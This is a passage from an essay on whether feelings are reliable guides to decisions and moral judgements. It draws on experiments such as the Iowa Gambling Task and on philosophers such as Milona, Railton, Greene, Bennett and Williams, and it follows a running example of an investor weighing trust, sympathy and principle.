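How often people bet is a better measure here than how much they earned, because luck widened the gap in earnings. At their betting rates, the three groups would have ended with about $24.20, $22.90 and $23.00 if the coins had fallen evenly. The groups were also small, and the 15 patients had damage in three different regions.

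All three groups bet often at the start. Healthy people became more cautious as they went on, especially after losing. They bet in 40.5% of the rounds that followed a loss, while the patients with impaired emotion bet in 85.2%. Shiv and colleagues attribute the difference to emotional reactions to earlier rounds. This explanation fits the pattern, but it is an inference because they did not measure what anyone felt.

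A healthy person's wariness after a loss is useful in the Iowa Gambling Task, because players do not understand the decks and can learn about them from each loss. In the coin game, everyone knew the odds and every bet was favourable. Players could learn nothing about the next toss from a lost one, and any reluctance to bet cost them money.

The result would have reversed again if tails had paid $1.50, which makes each bet worth 75 cents on average. Someone who bet in 83.7% of rounds would then expect to end with about $15.80, and someone who bet in 57.6% would expect about $17.10. The patients did well because they kept betting when betting was the right choice. The experiment doesn't show that they would have stopped otherwise, and the Iowa results suggest that they would not have.

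Shiv and colleagues mention a patient with ventromedial damage who drove on an icy road. Other drivers panicked, braked and skidded, but the patient calmly remembered not to brake and got across. As in the coin game, the patient already knew the correct response, so fear could only interfere. But people rarely know the correct response in advance. Shiv told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that many chief executives and leading lawyers might also be less emotional than most people, but added that patients with this kind of damage typically lose their jobs and friends.

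Pham's argument that feelings are adaptive signals helps reconcile the results of the two games. His 2007 review of the evidence on emotion and rationality describes judgements based on feelings as fast and fairly consistent, but also short-sighted and insensitive to amounts. Such judgements can serve people well over a lifetime and still fail in a particular setting. Becoming wary after a loss is a good habit when the odds are unknown, as they usually are outside a laboratory.

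### Overruling a liking

Brain damage weakens many feelings at once, while a careful decision-maker usually wants to set aside only one. *Thinking Too Much*, a 1991 paper by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, came closer to this situation. In their study, 49 students tasted and rated five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked for the American product-testing magazine *Consumer Reports*. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. The ratings of students who had not analysed their reasons agreed fairly well with the experts' rankings, with an average correlation of 0.55, compared with only 0.11 for those who had.

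Agreement with experts is a doubtful measure of success when the question is what one likes. In 1993, Wilson and several colleagues used a better measure, which was how satisfied people were with their choice later. They let students choose a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a well-known painting or a humorous poster. Of the students who had written down their reasons, 36% chose a humorous poster, compared with 5% of those who had not. When the researchers telephoned a few weeks later, the students who had written down their reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

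Wilson's explanation is that people often don't know why they like something, so they give reasons that are easy to put into words. It is easier to explain why a caption is funny than why a Monet is pleasing. They then adopt the preference their reasons imply, at least long enough to make the wrong choice.

These experiments had few participants, and most of the later support comes from related studies rather than large repetitions of the originals. In one such study, from 2000, Jennifer McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how appealing advertisements were but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon, which suggests that the harm doesn't extend to judgements of fact. A bolder idea, that people choose better between complicated options after a distraction than after careful thought, has done badly in tests. Mark Nieuwenstein and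 colleagues tested it on 399 people in 2015 and found no advantage.

Christopher Hsee has studied people who know what they would enjoy and choose something else. In a 1999 paper, he asked people to imagine choosing between a small heart-shaped chocolate worth 50 cents and a larger cockroach-shaped one worth $2. 46% expected to enjoy the cockroach more, but 68% chose it.

Hsee and colleagues (2003) called this habit "lay rationalism", meaning that people choose based on features that seem solid, such as price, size or measurable performance, rather than on how much they expect to enjoy something. In one experiment, people considered two stereo systems, one with more power and the other with a richer sound. The researchers described power as the objective feature to some people and richness of sound as the objective feature to others. Whichever feature seemed objective counted for more when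 people chose a stereo than when they predicted which one they would enjoy.

People may have good reasons for choosing what they expect to enjoy less. They might give the larger chocolate to a friend, or dislike waste. Many of the choices were also hypothetical, so people never found out what they would have enjoyed. The cockroach result is therefore better evidence that people feel obliged to justify their choices than that they choose badly.

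Jam, posters and chocolate are also the easiest cases for trusting a feeling, because people want them almost entirely for enjoyment. The experiments give the investor good reason not to talk herself out of thinking she would enjoy working with the man, but no reason to treat her liking for him as a sign of his honesty, which is a question of fact.

### Investors who recorded their feelings

A person can also notice a feeling without obeying or suppressing it. Myeong-Gu Seo and Lisa Feldman Barrett studied this in *Being Emotional During Decision Making* (2007). For 20 consecutive business days, 101 stock investors made decisions in an investment simulation and recorded their feelings on a website. Those who reported more intense feelings earned better returns. So did those who were better at telling their feelings apart, such as anger from nervousness, instead of just reporting that they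 felt bad. Seo and Barrett found that the investors who could tell their feelings apart were better at controlling the biases those feelings could cause.

The result contradicts the popular idea that good investors are unemotional, but it is a correlation. People who care more about investing may both feel more and do better. The money was also simulated, and it is easier to stay calm about losing simulated money than real money.

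Traders using real money showed a different pattern. In *Fear and Greed in Financial Markets* (2005), Andrew Lo, Dmitry Repin and Brett Steenbarger surveyed 80 day traders daily about their emotions for five weeks. Those who reacted more strongly to their gains and losses performed worse. This agrees with the coin game, where people's reactions to the previous result harmed them. The two studies are compatible if the damage comes mostly from letting the latest win or loss determine the next decision, rather than from strong feelings themselves. Neither study can confirm this, since neither changed what anyone felt.

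Seo and Barrett's finding suggests that the investor should describe her feelings more precisely before deciding how much weight to give them. "I like him" may mean that he amuses her, that she is flattered to be asked, or that she relaxes when he talks about money. The last of these might have some bearing on whether he is honest, but the others have very little.

### When a hunch has been trained

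The psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and others who make good decisions quickly, while Daniel Kahneman was best known for documenting the errors of intuitive judgement. They expected to disagree about intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on when to trust it. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with clear and prompt feedback, to learn the pattern.

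Firefighters and nurses can meet both conditions for many of their judgements. People who forecast the price of individual shares or distant political events cannot, because those events are barely predictable from any cue, and decades of experience do not help. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since people can feel as sure of an untrained hunch as of a trained one.

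People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of a doctor in the early twentieth century who had a reputation for spotting typhoid before patients showed symptoms. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting them.

The Iowa Gambling Task meets both conditions, because the payoffs follow a fixed pattern and players see the result of every card immediately. By the end, a healthy player's preference for the good decks, C and D, deserves trust, whether it comes from a bodily feeling or from rough arithmetic. An early preference does not, and an irrelevant feeling can do the most harm at that stage. In *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty*, Priolo, D'Alessandro and colleagues had 134 people play the game and showed some of them a disgusting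 picture whenever they chose a good deck. These players chose the good decks less often than people who saw no pictures, but only during the first 20 cards. After that, what they had learned about the decks seems to have outweighed the disgust. Showing the picture with the bad decks made no difference.

In many serious choices, people never get past the equivalent of those first 20 cards. Most people choose a spouse, a house or a business partner only a few times, and they may wait years to learn how the choice turned out. They also get one-sided feedback. If the investor turns the man down, she will probably never find out whether he was honest, so she cannot learn from the people she wrongly distrusted.

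But a one-time choice may include judgements a person has made thousands of times. The investor has spent her whole life finding out whose company she enjoys, usually within an afternoon. Her feeling about the working days is therefore well trained, though four lunches are a narrow sample of what those days would be like. She has had much less practice judging who will be honest with £60,000 of her money.

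For that question, she can ask someone with more experience, such as an accountant who has seen the books of a hundred small businesses. She can also put £2,000 into a single catering job before she commits the rest. This would test whether he is competent and keeps proper records. It is a weaker test of his honesty, because a man who wants the other £58,000 has a strong reason to be honest with the first £2,000.

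## Can a feeling be evidence of what is good or right?

Whether the investor's acquaintance is honest is a factual question that his later conduct will help answer. Some feelings bear instead on what is good or right. Suppose the investor lends him money, the business fails, and he loses his home while still owing her £5,000. When she thinks of suing him, she feels it would be cruel. Her sympathy may be evidence that suing him would be wrong, or it may only be a fact about her.

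This is harder to settle than his honesty. The accounts will eventually show which partners were honest, so she can check how well her liking for them predicted honesty. To check her sympathy the same way, she would need a list of cases in which suing someone was wrong, and people usually consult their feelings to make one. Philosophers therefore disagree about whether feelings can justify beliefs about value and, if they can, whether anything else does.

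### Seeing that something is good

One old answer is that emotions reveal value much as sight reveals colour. Milona (2016), in *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously*, calls this view sentimental perceptualism and defends it. On this view, all substantive knowledge of good and bad, right and wrong depends on emotion, as knowledge of the physical world depends on the senses. ("Substantive" excludes truths that follow from the meanings of words.) In Sabine Döring's example, someone sees a carer punish a toddler harshly and feels indignant. The punishment seems unjust to the onlooker, just as a cat seems to be on a mat to someone who sees it there. In both cases, people may believe what seems to be so unless they have a reason not to.

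The view explains why people who think something is bad usually want to avoid it. It also gives moral justification a starting point, because nobody could justify a belief about value if every such belief needed support from another.

Rationalists think that feelings are dispensable. According to *Moral Experience*, they hold that experience matters only for learning the non-moral facts of a situation, and that reason supplies the moral knowledge. Some, such as Michael Huemer, still accept the comparison with perception but replace the emotional experience with an intellectual one. On such a view, when people think carefully about punishing an innocent person, it may strike them as wrong without their feeling anything, just as it strikes them that two things equal to a third are equal to each other.

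The intellectual version works best for general principles, because it is modeled on mathematics. The emotional version works best for particular cases, since the onlooker can be sure that this punishment is unjust without being able to say how harsh a just punishment may be. A rationalist can reply that the onlooker is applying a principle without being able to state it. That reply is hard to disprove, but also hard to support when nobody can state the principle.

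Johnston (2001), in *The Authority of Affect*, argues for the emotional side by appealing to attraction and repulsion, which are more basic than emotions. He asks us to imagine someone with a strong urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise but no interest in opening doors or in how the knobs feel. This person might act on the urge but would find their own behaviour baffling, and it would not help if resisting were painful and giving in were a relief, as with compulsive hand-washing. Believing that an action is worthwhile does not always help either. Johnston describes a lecturer teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time who sincerely believes in the course but feels nothing and has to force himself to finish the class.

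Johnston concludes that these cases lack any sense of the action's appeal. Affect can make a desire or an act seem fitting in a way that "silences any demand for justification". He thinks it can do this because it reveals an appeal that is really there.

His opponents are projectivists, who think the world contains no such values and people project their own feelings onto it. Johnston objects that a projectivist must treat revulsion at injuring someone like the doorknob urge, as a mere push or pull in the mind. But people who feel the revulsion would want it back if it began to fade, because they take injuring others to be bad whether or not they feel revulsion at it. Nobody has a similar reason to preserve an urge to turn doorknobs.

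This is a good account of how feelings seem to the person who has them, but a mistaken feeling can seem just as fitting. In one of Johnston's own examples, a man is ruining his life by playing chess on the internet. His love of the game makes his playing intelligible, and he may be right that chess is appealing, but he should still stop. Johnston also admits that a thoroughly corrupt person might become happily absorbed in running a concentration camp. The investor's sympathy likewise makes it understandable that she would spare the man, but that is not yet a reason to think she ought to.

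### Feelings that people judge to be wrong

Michael Brady accepts that emotions present things as good or bad, but denies that they justify beliefs in the way that sight does. In Brady's view, an emotion keeps people's attention on its object, which leads them to look for reasons for and against the feeling instead of assuming it is justified.

Ordinary conversation supports Brady. People don't ask for someone's reasons for seeing a cat, although they may ask whether the light was good. But it makes sense to ask why the onlooker is indignant, and the answer might be that the toddler had only spilled some milk. That fact seems to justify by itself the belief that the punishment was unjust.

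Milona replies that emotions, like sight, only direct attention, and that it takes a careful person to go on to reflect. Animals get angry without asking whether they should. This answers the point about attention but not the one about reasons. Johnston's paper suggests a better reply, which is that someone who felt nothing might know about the milk but fail to see that it mattered. If so, feelings help people find reasons, and add less once they have found them. If the investor can say exactly what would be cruel about suing, she should not count her sympathy as an additional reason.

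Another objection concerns recalcitrant emotions, which persist even though the person judges them unwarranted. Someone may know that a spider is harmless and still fear it. In *No Need to Get Emotional?*, András Szigeti (2013) argues that if feelings can persist against our best judgement, it is hard to see why they should be the "highest court of appeal" on questions of value.

Milona answers with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. One line still looks longer to people who have measured both, but they still rely on their senses to know the lengths, because measuring also relies on sight. Similarly, a woman frightened by a snake may recognise it as a harmless corn snake and dismiss her fear. In doing so, she relies on beliefs about what would make a snake a threat, such as the belief that pain is bad, and Milona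 thinks those beliefs come from earlier feelings.

The analogy is imperfect, because we think a person who fears a harmless spider is slightly irrational, but we do not criticise anyone for seeing the lines as unequal. Milona points out that people can be at fault for misperceiving things, as when someone with foolish beliefs about ghosts hears voices in creaking floorboards. But such cases are unusual, whereas people criticise each other's fear, anger and envy every day, so in this respect emotions are more like beliefs than sight.

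Even so, the reply succeeds against Szigeti's argument. Recalcitrance shows that a feeling can be wrong and that people can know it is wrong, but it doesn't show whether they know this through reason alone or through other feelings.

### Emotions as rules of thumb

Szigeti himself thinks that emotions are heuristics, mental short cuts that replace a hard question with an easier one. People judge how wrong an action was by how guilty they feel about it, and how severely to punish someone by how outraged they are. This works well in familiar situations, sometimes better than careful reasoning, so Szigeti accepts that a feeling gives people some reason for a belief about value. He even allows that when a feeling persists against a person's judgement, the feeling is sometimes right and the judgement wrong. He denies only that feelings can settle a dispute over such a belief.

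If emotions are short cuts, they should fail in predictable situations. Guilt is suited to cases where one person visibly hurts another. Szigeti argues that guilt weakens when more people contribute to a harm, when the harm takes longer, and when it is spread over more victims. People who help to pollute a river may therefore feel little or no guilt, although their share of the blame doesn't shrink in the same way.

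Milona replies that physics depends on observation even though nobody can see a proton. Similarly, people can know from their feelings that illness is bad for someone, add that morality requires concern for others' welfare, and conclude that polluting the river is wrong. This keeps the perceptual view consistent, but the conclusion now depends mostly on reasoning. Both philosophers would advise the polluter not to treat a clear conscience as evidence of having done nothing wrong.

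Philosophers disagree over how feelings respond to new information. Many compare emotions to alarm bells, which ring at any smoke. Milona thinks a guard dog is a better comparison, because emotions can change as we learn more. Anger at someone who steps on your toe, for example, usually fades when you see that they stumbled. A feeling that changes in this way is better evidence than one that stays the same whatever a person learns.

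### Checking one feeling with another

Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable Emotions and Ethical Knowledge*, concedes that emotions are often wrong about ethics. People who grow up in a homophobic society may feel indignant when a gay couple kiss in public, and someone in a bad mood may take offence at an innocent remark. Hutton argues that people can still gain knowledge from unreliable feelings if they notice warning signs and suspend judgement in response. These include embarrassment at one's own anger, a sense of doubt, a mood with no apparent cause, and conflict with an existing belief.

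Hutton illustrates this with an imaginary woman, Amina, who has 1,000 moral feelings, of which 800 are right. She feels uneasy about 200 of the 1,000. Her unease is unreliable too, since 160 of those 200 feelings are wrong but 40 are right. If she forms beliefs only from the other 800 feelings, 760 of those beliefs (95%) are true.

The result depends on the two kinds of feeling being mistaken in different cases. People who learned to be indignant at gay couples probably also learned to think their indignation was proper, so they feel no unease about it. The last row of the table shows what happens if half of Amina's 200 mistaken feelings are of this sort and she still feels uneasy about 80% of the rest.

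| Feelings Amina acts on | Beliefs she forms | True beliefs | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Those without unease, in Hutton's example | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Those without unease, if she never doubts half of her mistaken feelings | 880 | 760 | 86% |

Checking still helps her, but it helps least with the prejudices she shares with everyone she knows. Hutton acknowledges that someone raised on a thoroughly bad moral ideology may be unable to correct their feelings by comparing them with their beliefs. Eckl (2025), in *Taking Our Feelings Towards Animals Seriously*, concludes that if moral thinking requires feelings, people should examine them more strictly.

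### Railton and Greene on learned intuitions

Amina's starting figure of 80% is invented, and the value of checking depends on how reliable people's moral feelings are to begin with. Peter Railton (2014) is optimistic about them. In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, he argues that the affective system is a flexible learning system that keeps updating a person's sense of what is worth doing, whereas many psychologists had described moral intuitions as quick, automatic reactions. On this view, an intuition can contain information that a person cannot put into words.

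His main example is an imaginary defence lawyer in a murder trial. The evidence is on her side, but she has a growing feeling that she is not reaching the jury. She gives up her usual cool, meticulous style, speaks from the heart, and wins. She could not have explained beforehand what was wrong, but years in court had taught her to sense it.

Railton also reconsiders a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt about Mark and Julie, an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once. They use several kinds of birth control, and the experience brings them closer. Most people condemn them, and continue to do so even when they cannot find a reason that fits the story. Haidt calls this "moral dumbfounding". Railton thinks the reaction is sensible, because the two risked serious damage to their relationship and were lucky to avoid it.

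Evidence from animals supports the idea that such learning goes beyond habit. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, describes recordings of brain activity in rats resting after exploring a maze. The activity traced routes through the maze, including short cuts the rats had never taken. If human brains work out social situations in a similar way, people can have sound intuitions about unfamiliar cases, and can sometimes see past the norms of their own community.

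The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, agrees that intuitions are learned and often clever, but argues that good learning also needs a representative set of cases and feedback that matches what we really value. He contrasts this with a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. When experimenters let the rat eat until it wants no more and then return it to the lever, in some conditions it goes on pressing. Pressing still feels right to the rat, even though it no longer has a reason to press.

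Greene thinks that the feedback is bad when groups disagree, as they do about abortion or capital punishment. People learn which opinions their own side rewards, and a quick learner will soon pick up its prejudices. He changes Railton's trial to show that someone can be attuned to other people and still be wrong. In his version, the prosecutor is even better at sensing a jury's mood and uses this skill to arouse its racial fears, so the jury convicts an innocent man.

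He adds that when moral intuitions conflict, they must be wrong at least half the time. This is true of any two people who contradict each other, but not of people in general. If 90 people in 100 have the correct intuition, only 10 are wrong. People also disagree about moral arguments, so disagreement alone doesn't show that reasoning is the safer guide.

Feelings mislead in a different way when a problem is unusual, because they come from cases unlike the present one. In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people feel that pushing him would be wrong. Greene points out that they learned to recoil from violence in a world where it nearly always does harm, whereas in this case it is assumed to do good. He therefore gives the feeling little weight and doesn't accept it as an objection to utilitarianism,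 the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall.

Railton can reply to Greene in two ways. First, if people learn the way rats learn a maze, they have a model of how actions lead to results, not just a habit of feeling bad about pushing. Greene concedes in a footnote that some moral intuitions may come from such a model, but answers that people cannot inspect or adjust an unconscious model when circumstances change. Second, Greene also starts from an assumption, that it is better for more people to be happy. He says that this assumption applies equally well in strange cases because it attaches value to a goal instead of to a type of action. This makes the assumption more flexible, but doesn't show that it is true.

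The two agree on more than their tone suggests. Railton accepts that intuitions give only provisional support and can be no better than the experience behind them, and the earlier conditions for trusting expert hunches imply much the same. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a later article in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, applies this to Railton's case, arguing that even if sophisticated learning produces our intuitions, philosophers who rely on one in an argument still need to give a reason to trust it. The investor's reason might be that she has both enforced and forgiven debts before and has seen what happened to the people involved.

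### The test of disgust

Anyone who trusts sympathy because it may contain unspoken wisdom has to consider whether disgust does too. In 1997, soon after scientists announced the birth of the cloned sheep Dolly, the American bioethicist Leon Kass called for a ban on human cloning in his essay *The Wisdom of Repugnance*. He conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he held that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom", which reason cannot fully put into words. He compared cloning with practices such as father-daughter incest and eating human flesh, and argued that people are not mistaken to be horrified by these even if they cannot fully explain what is wrong with them.

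This resembles Railton's defence of the reaction to Mark and Julie, but that defence is much weaker when applied to cloning. Families have long experience of what sexual relationships do to them, and over many generations evolution may have favoured people who avoided incest. Nobody had any experience of human clones. On Greene's account, disgust at cloning must come from its resemblance to something else, and no one can judge whether the resemblance matters until that other thing is identified. Kass also gave some ordinary arguments, such as that cloning would confuse family relationships and turn having children into a kind of manufacture. People can assess these without feeling any disgust.

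In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that disgust is about contamination, not harm. In experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, people refused to drink juice that a cockroach had touched, even when they knew the cockroach was sterilised. Societies have repeatedly extended the idea of contamination to groups of people, including Jews, gay people and members of low castes, and have treated their touch or presence as defiling. By contrast, indignation involves the thought that someone has done wrong or caused harm, and other people can examine that claim. Nussbaum concludes that disgust alone is never a good reason to make something illegal. When an act such as murder disgusts people, the harm to the victim is reason enough to punish it.

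Defenders of disgust can reply that this history includes only its failures. The legal scholar Dan Kahan has argued that people need disgust to condemn cruelty properly. Johnston says that people used to shooting at targets often wince and miss when they first aim at an animal, and thinks they learn to ignore something real as they become hunters. Nussbaum could say that such people are responding to harm, so their feeling isn't disgust in her sense. That is reasonable, but if she reclassified every revulsion that turned out to be right, her claim that disgust misleads us would be true by definition.

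Showing that irrelevant smells and tastes produce moral disgust would discredit it more directly. Hutton cites a 2015 review that found unpleasant smells and tastes had a reliable, small to medium effect on moral judgements. But in 2020 Eric Ghelfi and colleagues reported that eleven laboratories had repeated an influential experiment in which people drank something bitter before judging other people's conduct, and had found no significant effect among 1,137 participants. Stronger evidence against moral disgust comes from looking at the people it has been used against.

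### Trusting warmth but not disgust

The origins of warm feelings and disgust do not justify a general rule of trusting warm feelings and distrusting disgust. Disgust may have evolved to protect people from disease, and tenderness presumably evolved to make them look after their children. Neither purpose is the same as finding out what is right. Greene thinks that the feelings that help people cooperate within a group also lead them to favour it over outsiders. People learn whom to like from the same families and neighbours who teach them whom to find disgusting.

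The idea that warmth is harmless can't justify the rule either. Misplaced warmth tends to hurt someone who is absent, such as the better candidate who doesn't get the job because the employer liked somebody else. That harm is harder to see than the harm of disgust, which usually falls on the person who arouses it.

Nussbaum's point about contamination suggests a better rule, which is to ask what each feeling is about and whether it is accurate. Disgust at rotten meat presents the meat as dangerous to eat, which it is. Disgust at a gay couple presents them as contaminating, which is false, so it is no evidence that they are doing wrong. Sympathy is typically about someone's suffering, which is usually real and always matters to what one should do, so it has a better claim to moral weight than most disgust. Simple liking does less well on this test, because it is mostly about how pleasant someone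 is, and being pleasant does not make a person deserve more mercy.

To apply the test, the investor can find out whether the man has lost his home and whether repaying £5,000 would leave him without enough to live on. She can also ask whether she would feel the same about a debtor in his position who had never made her laugh.

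## Should sympathy ever overrule principle?

Suppose the investor learns that the man has lost his home and that repaying £5,000 would leave him in poverty. Her sympathy is a response to real hardship, but she may still believe she ought to sue. Perhaps she lent him money she was managing for her nephew, and she thinks a trustee must never give away a child's money out of pity. She cannot decide between the feeling and the principle by checking the facts again.

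Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, uses "sympathy" for every sort of fellow feeling, such as pity for a lonely person or reluctance to bring misfortune on someone. These feelings are not judgements about what one ought to do, so they can conflict with such judgements. When a sick child screams and clings to his mother at the sight of the doctor, she feels for him, but she would be wrong to send the doctor away. Her principle should win in this case because it is a good one, but Bennett is more interested in people whose principles are bad.

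### Huck, Himmler and Edwards

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a white boy travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped slavery. As they approach free territory, Huck's conscience torments him. He grew up among people who regard slaves as property, so he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He is even more shocked when Jim says he will have his own children stolen if their owner refuses to sell them. Huck sets off in a canoe to report him. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he ever had, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell them the truth, cannot get the words out, and says "He's white."

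Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons are on the side of conscience. Huck can explain what he owes Jim's owner, but it never occurs to him that nobody can own a person. He fails to do what he believes is right and despises himself for it.

Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, also felt a conflict between sympathy and principle, but he followed his principles. In a speech to SS generals, he said that most of them knew what it was to see 1,000 corpses lying together, and he praised them for going through with the killing while remaining "decent fellows". Bennett takes him to mean that only weak men deadened their sympathies, while strong men kept them and killed anyway. When Himmler's doctor protested at the suffering, Himmler replied that it would be a great burden for him to bear. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which the doctor attributed to this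 conflict. Himmler had reason to portray himself as tender-hearted, so his words are weak evidence of what he felt, but they show that a man can present overriding pity as a moral achievement.

Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, seems to have felt no conflict between sympathy and principle. He argued that God is infinitely excellent, so any offence against God is infinitely bad and deserves eternal torment. He also said that the saints in heaven will watch the damned suffer without pity, because they will know that God has none. Bennett calls this morality worse than Himmler's, although Edwards tormented nobody. It is also hard to correct, because anyone who thinks it improper to pity the damned will dismiss any pity they feel as a mistake, rather than take it as a sign that the doctrine is wrong.

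### How each can check the other

Back on the raft, Huck reasons that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. He decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever comes "handiest at the time". Bennett thinks this is a mistake even for someone as kind as Huck, because principles guide people when anger, depression or selfishness has dulled their sympathies. Huck also overlooked that he could change his principles. The poet Wilfred Owen changed his after he went to the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and watched men die there. He came to reject the idea that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country.

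Bennett therefore wants people to keep their sympathies sharp and use them to question their principles, but he does not give sympathy "a blank cheque". He thinks fighting for the Allies in the Second World War was right, and that a soldier sickened by particular horrors would have been right not to become a pacifist. The investor could apply this advice by keeping her rule against giving away her nephew's money but dropping the assumption that the rule requires immediate repayment. The nephew may lose nothing if the man pays over five years.

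Such compromises are not always available, and Bennett offers no rule for deciding which side should win. The conflict can also feel the same whether sympathy or principle is in the wrong. The mother who hands her child to the doctor thinks she is resisting a weakness for the sake of something more important, and Himmler thought the same about himself. People can't solve this by recognizing that their own morality is bad, because holding a principle means accepting it. Calling it bad while holding it is as incoherent as saying "I believe this, but it is false." People can accept only that some of their principles are probably wrong, without knowing which.

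When sympathy conflicts with principle, a person should become less confident in the principle. Suppose, using invented figures, that in yes-or-no decisions a person's principles are right 90% of the time and their sympathies 70%, and that the two go wrong independently. They will disagree in 34 of 100 decisions, and the principles will be right in 27 of those. The person should usually still follow the principle, but the chance that it is right has fallen from 90% to 79%, which is a reason to think again before doing anything irreversible. If the principles were right only 60% of the time, the sympathies would be the better guide, because they would be right in 28 of 46 disagreements. The answer therefore depends on how good the principles are, and people can be confident in terrible ones, as Himmler probably was.

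Sympathy and principle may also go wrong together. In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) argues that Huck's society shaped his sympathies as well as his principles. Huck feels for Jim but not for Jim's wife and children, and he feels sorry for the man who owns the children. Late in the novel, slave hunters capture Jim and lock him in a cabin. Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him, but they spend three weeks acting out an escape in the style of Tom's adventure novels. They put part of a candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth, and fill the cabin with rats and snakes. Huck shows no concern. He finally concludes that Jim is "white inside", which lets him go on thinking that slavery is right for other Black people.

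Clarke faults Huck for deciding to stop thinking about right and wrong. Huck knew that some people opposed slavery, and some of them worked just across the river from his home town, so he could have found out why. This is a good objection to relying on sympathy alone, but Bennett does not recommend that. Thinking harder on the raft would not have helped Huck while he was reasoning from the slave owners' assumptions, which implied that he should turn Jim in. His sympathy stopped him from doing a terrible thing to one man. He needed to hear arguments from outside his own society before he could see that it would be just as terrible to do it to anyone else in slavery.

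### Jim and the twenty captives

It is easy to side with sympathy against slavery or genocide. The harder cases involve principles that many thoughtful people accept, such as saving as many lives as possible. In *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarian theory, and Bernard Williams attacks it with a story about a man called Jim.

Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he comes to a town square where soldiers have tied up twenty local people. The captain is about to have them shot as a warning to protesters. As a courtesy to a foreign guest, he offers to release the others if Jim shoots one of them. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim has no chance of overpowering the soldiers, and the captives and the other villagers beg him to accept.

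A utilitarian thinks it is obvious that Jim should shoot. Williams thinks the utilitarian is "probably right" that he should, but denies that it is obvious. He thinks it matters that Jim himself would be the killer, and that a utilitarian gives this fact no weight. *On the Wrong Track*, an article on moral psychology, takes his point to be that the choice should be agonising. It adds that most healthy people find such choices difficult, unlike some patients with brain damage.

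In a companion case, Williams describes George, a chemist with a family to support who opposes chemical and biological weapons. He is offered a job developing them, and if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and push the work further. A utilitarian would tell George to accept, but Williams thinks he should refuse.

One difference may be that nobody in the square would be worse off if Jim accepts. The person he shoots would have died anyway. If he chooses by lot, every captive goes from certain death to a 95% chance of survival. Doubts about the captain's honesty do not change this. Williams notes in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, that if the captain breaks his word, the captives will be no worse off than if Jim had refused, so any chance that he keeps it counts in favour of accepting.

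### The charge of squeamishness

A utilitarian might tell Jim that his reluctance is just squeamishness, and that he is putting his own discomfort ahead of other people's lives. Williams admits this is a powerful thing to say to someone, but argues that it adds nothing to the case for shooting.

His argument depends on whether Jim's horror is a sign that shooting the captive would be wrong or only part of the outcome to be weighed. If it is only an unpleasant experience, it counts for almost nothing against nineteen lives. But Jim takes it as a sign that shooting would be wrong, and calling it unpleasant does not show that he is mistaken. He will agree that it is only an unpleasant experience if he already sees things as a utilitarian does, but then he no longer needs persuading. Accusing him of squeamishness therefore only invites him to look at his feelings from the utilitarian point of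 view. The nineteen lives are an excellent reason to shoot, but Jim already knew about them, so the accusation gives him no new reason.

Williams thinks Jim would lose something important by accepting the invitation. People's sense of right and wrong consists partly of such feelings and what they feel they could live with. A man who learns to regard his horror at killing as a sort of headache has cut himself off from part of his own moral outlook. Williams calls this a loss of integrity, in the literal sense of being whole.

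He makes a similar argument about actions. Utilitarians must be ready to abandon any commitment, even one they have built their lives around, whenever doing so would produce a better overall result. Which action produces the best result depends partly on other people's plans. Jim has to consider killing someone only because the captain and Pedro intend to kill twenty. If he always does what produces the best overall result, his decisions depend on everyone's aims together rather than on what he cares about most.

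A utilitarian can reply that someone who cares most about other people's wellbeing would be acting on their own deepest commitment by shooting. Any plausible morality also requires people to set their commitments aside in an emergency. Integrity in this sense doesn't guarantee acting well either, since Himmler also acted on what he cared about most. Williams wants Jim to begin by trying to understand his reaction, instead of discounting it or adding it to the utilitarian calculation. He does not claim that integrity settles what Jim should do.

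### Feelings that should not count

Some feelings clearly should not affect the decision. Williams imagines a society with a small racial minority that does no particular harm. The majority are so prejudiced that the sight of these people upsets them, and attempts to change their minds would be slow and mostly useless. If someone proposes removing the minority, a utilitarian who counts everyone's distress may conclude that they should be removed. Suppose, with invented figures, that removal would lower the wellbeing of 1,000 minority members by 50 units each and raise that of a million other people by a tenth of a unit each. The total gain would be 100,000 units and the loss only 50,000.

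Utilitarians can avoid this conclusion by giving no weight to distress that is irrational by their own standards. Someone who cared equally about everyone's wellbeing would not be upset by harmless neighbours. But Williams points out that the same rule applies to Jim. If shooting one captive is the best thing to do, then his horror at doing it is also irrational by utilitarian standards and gets no weight.

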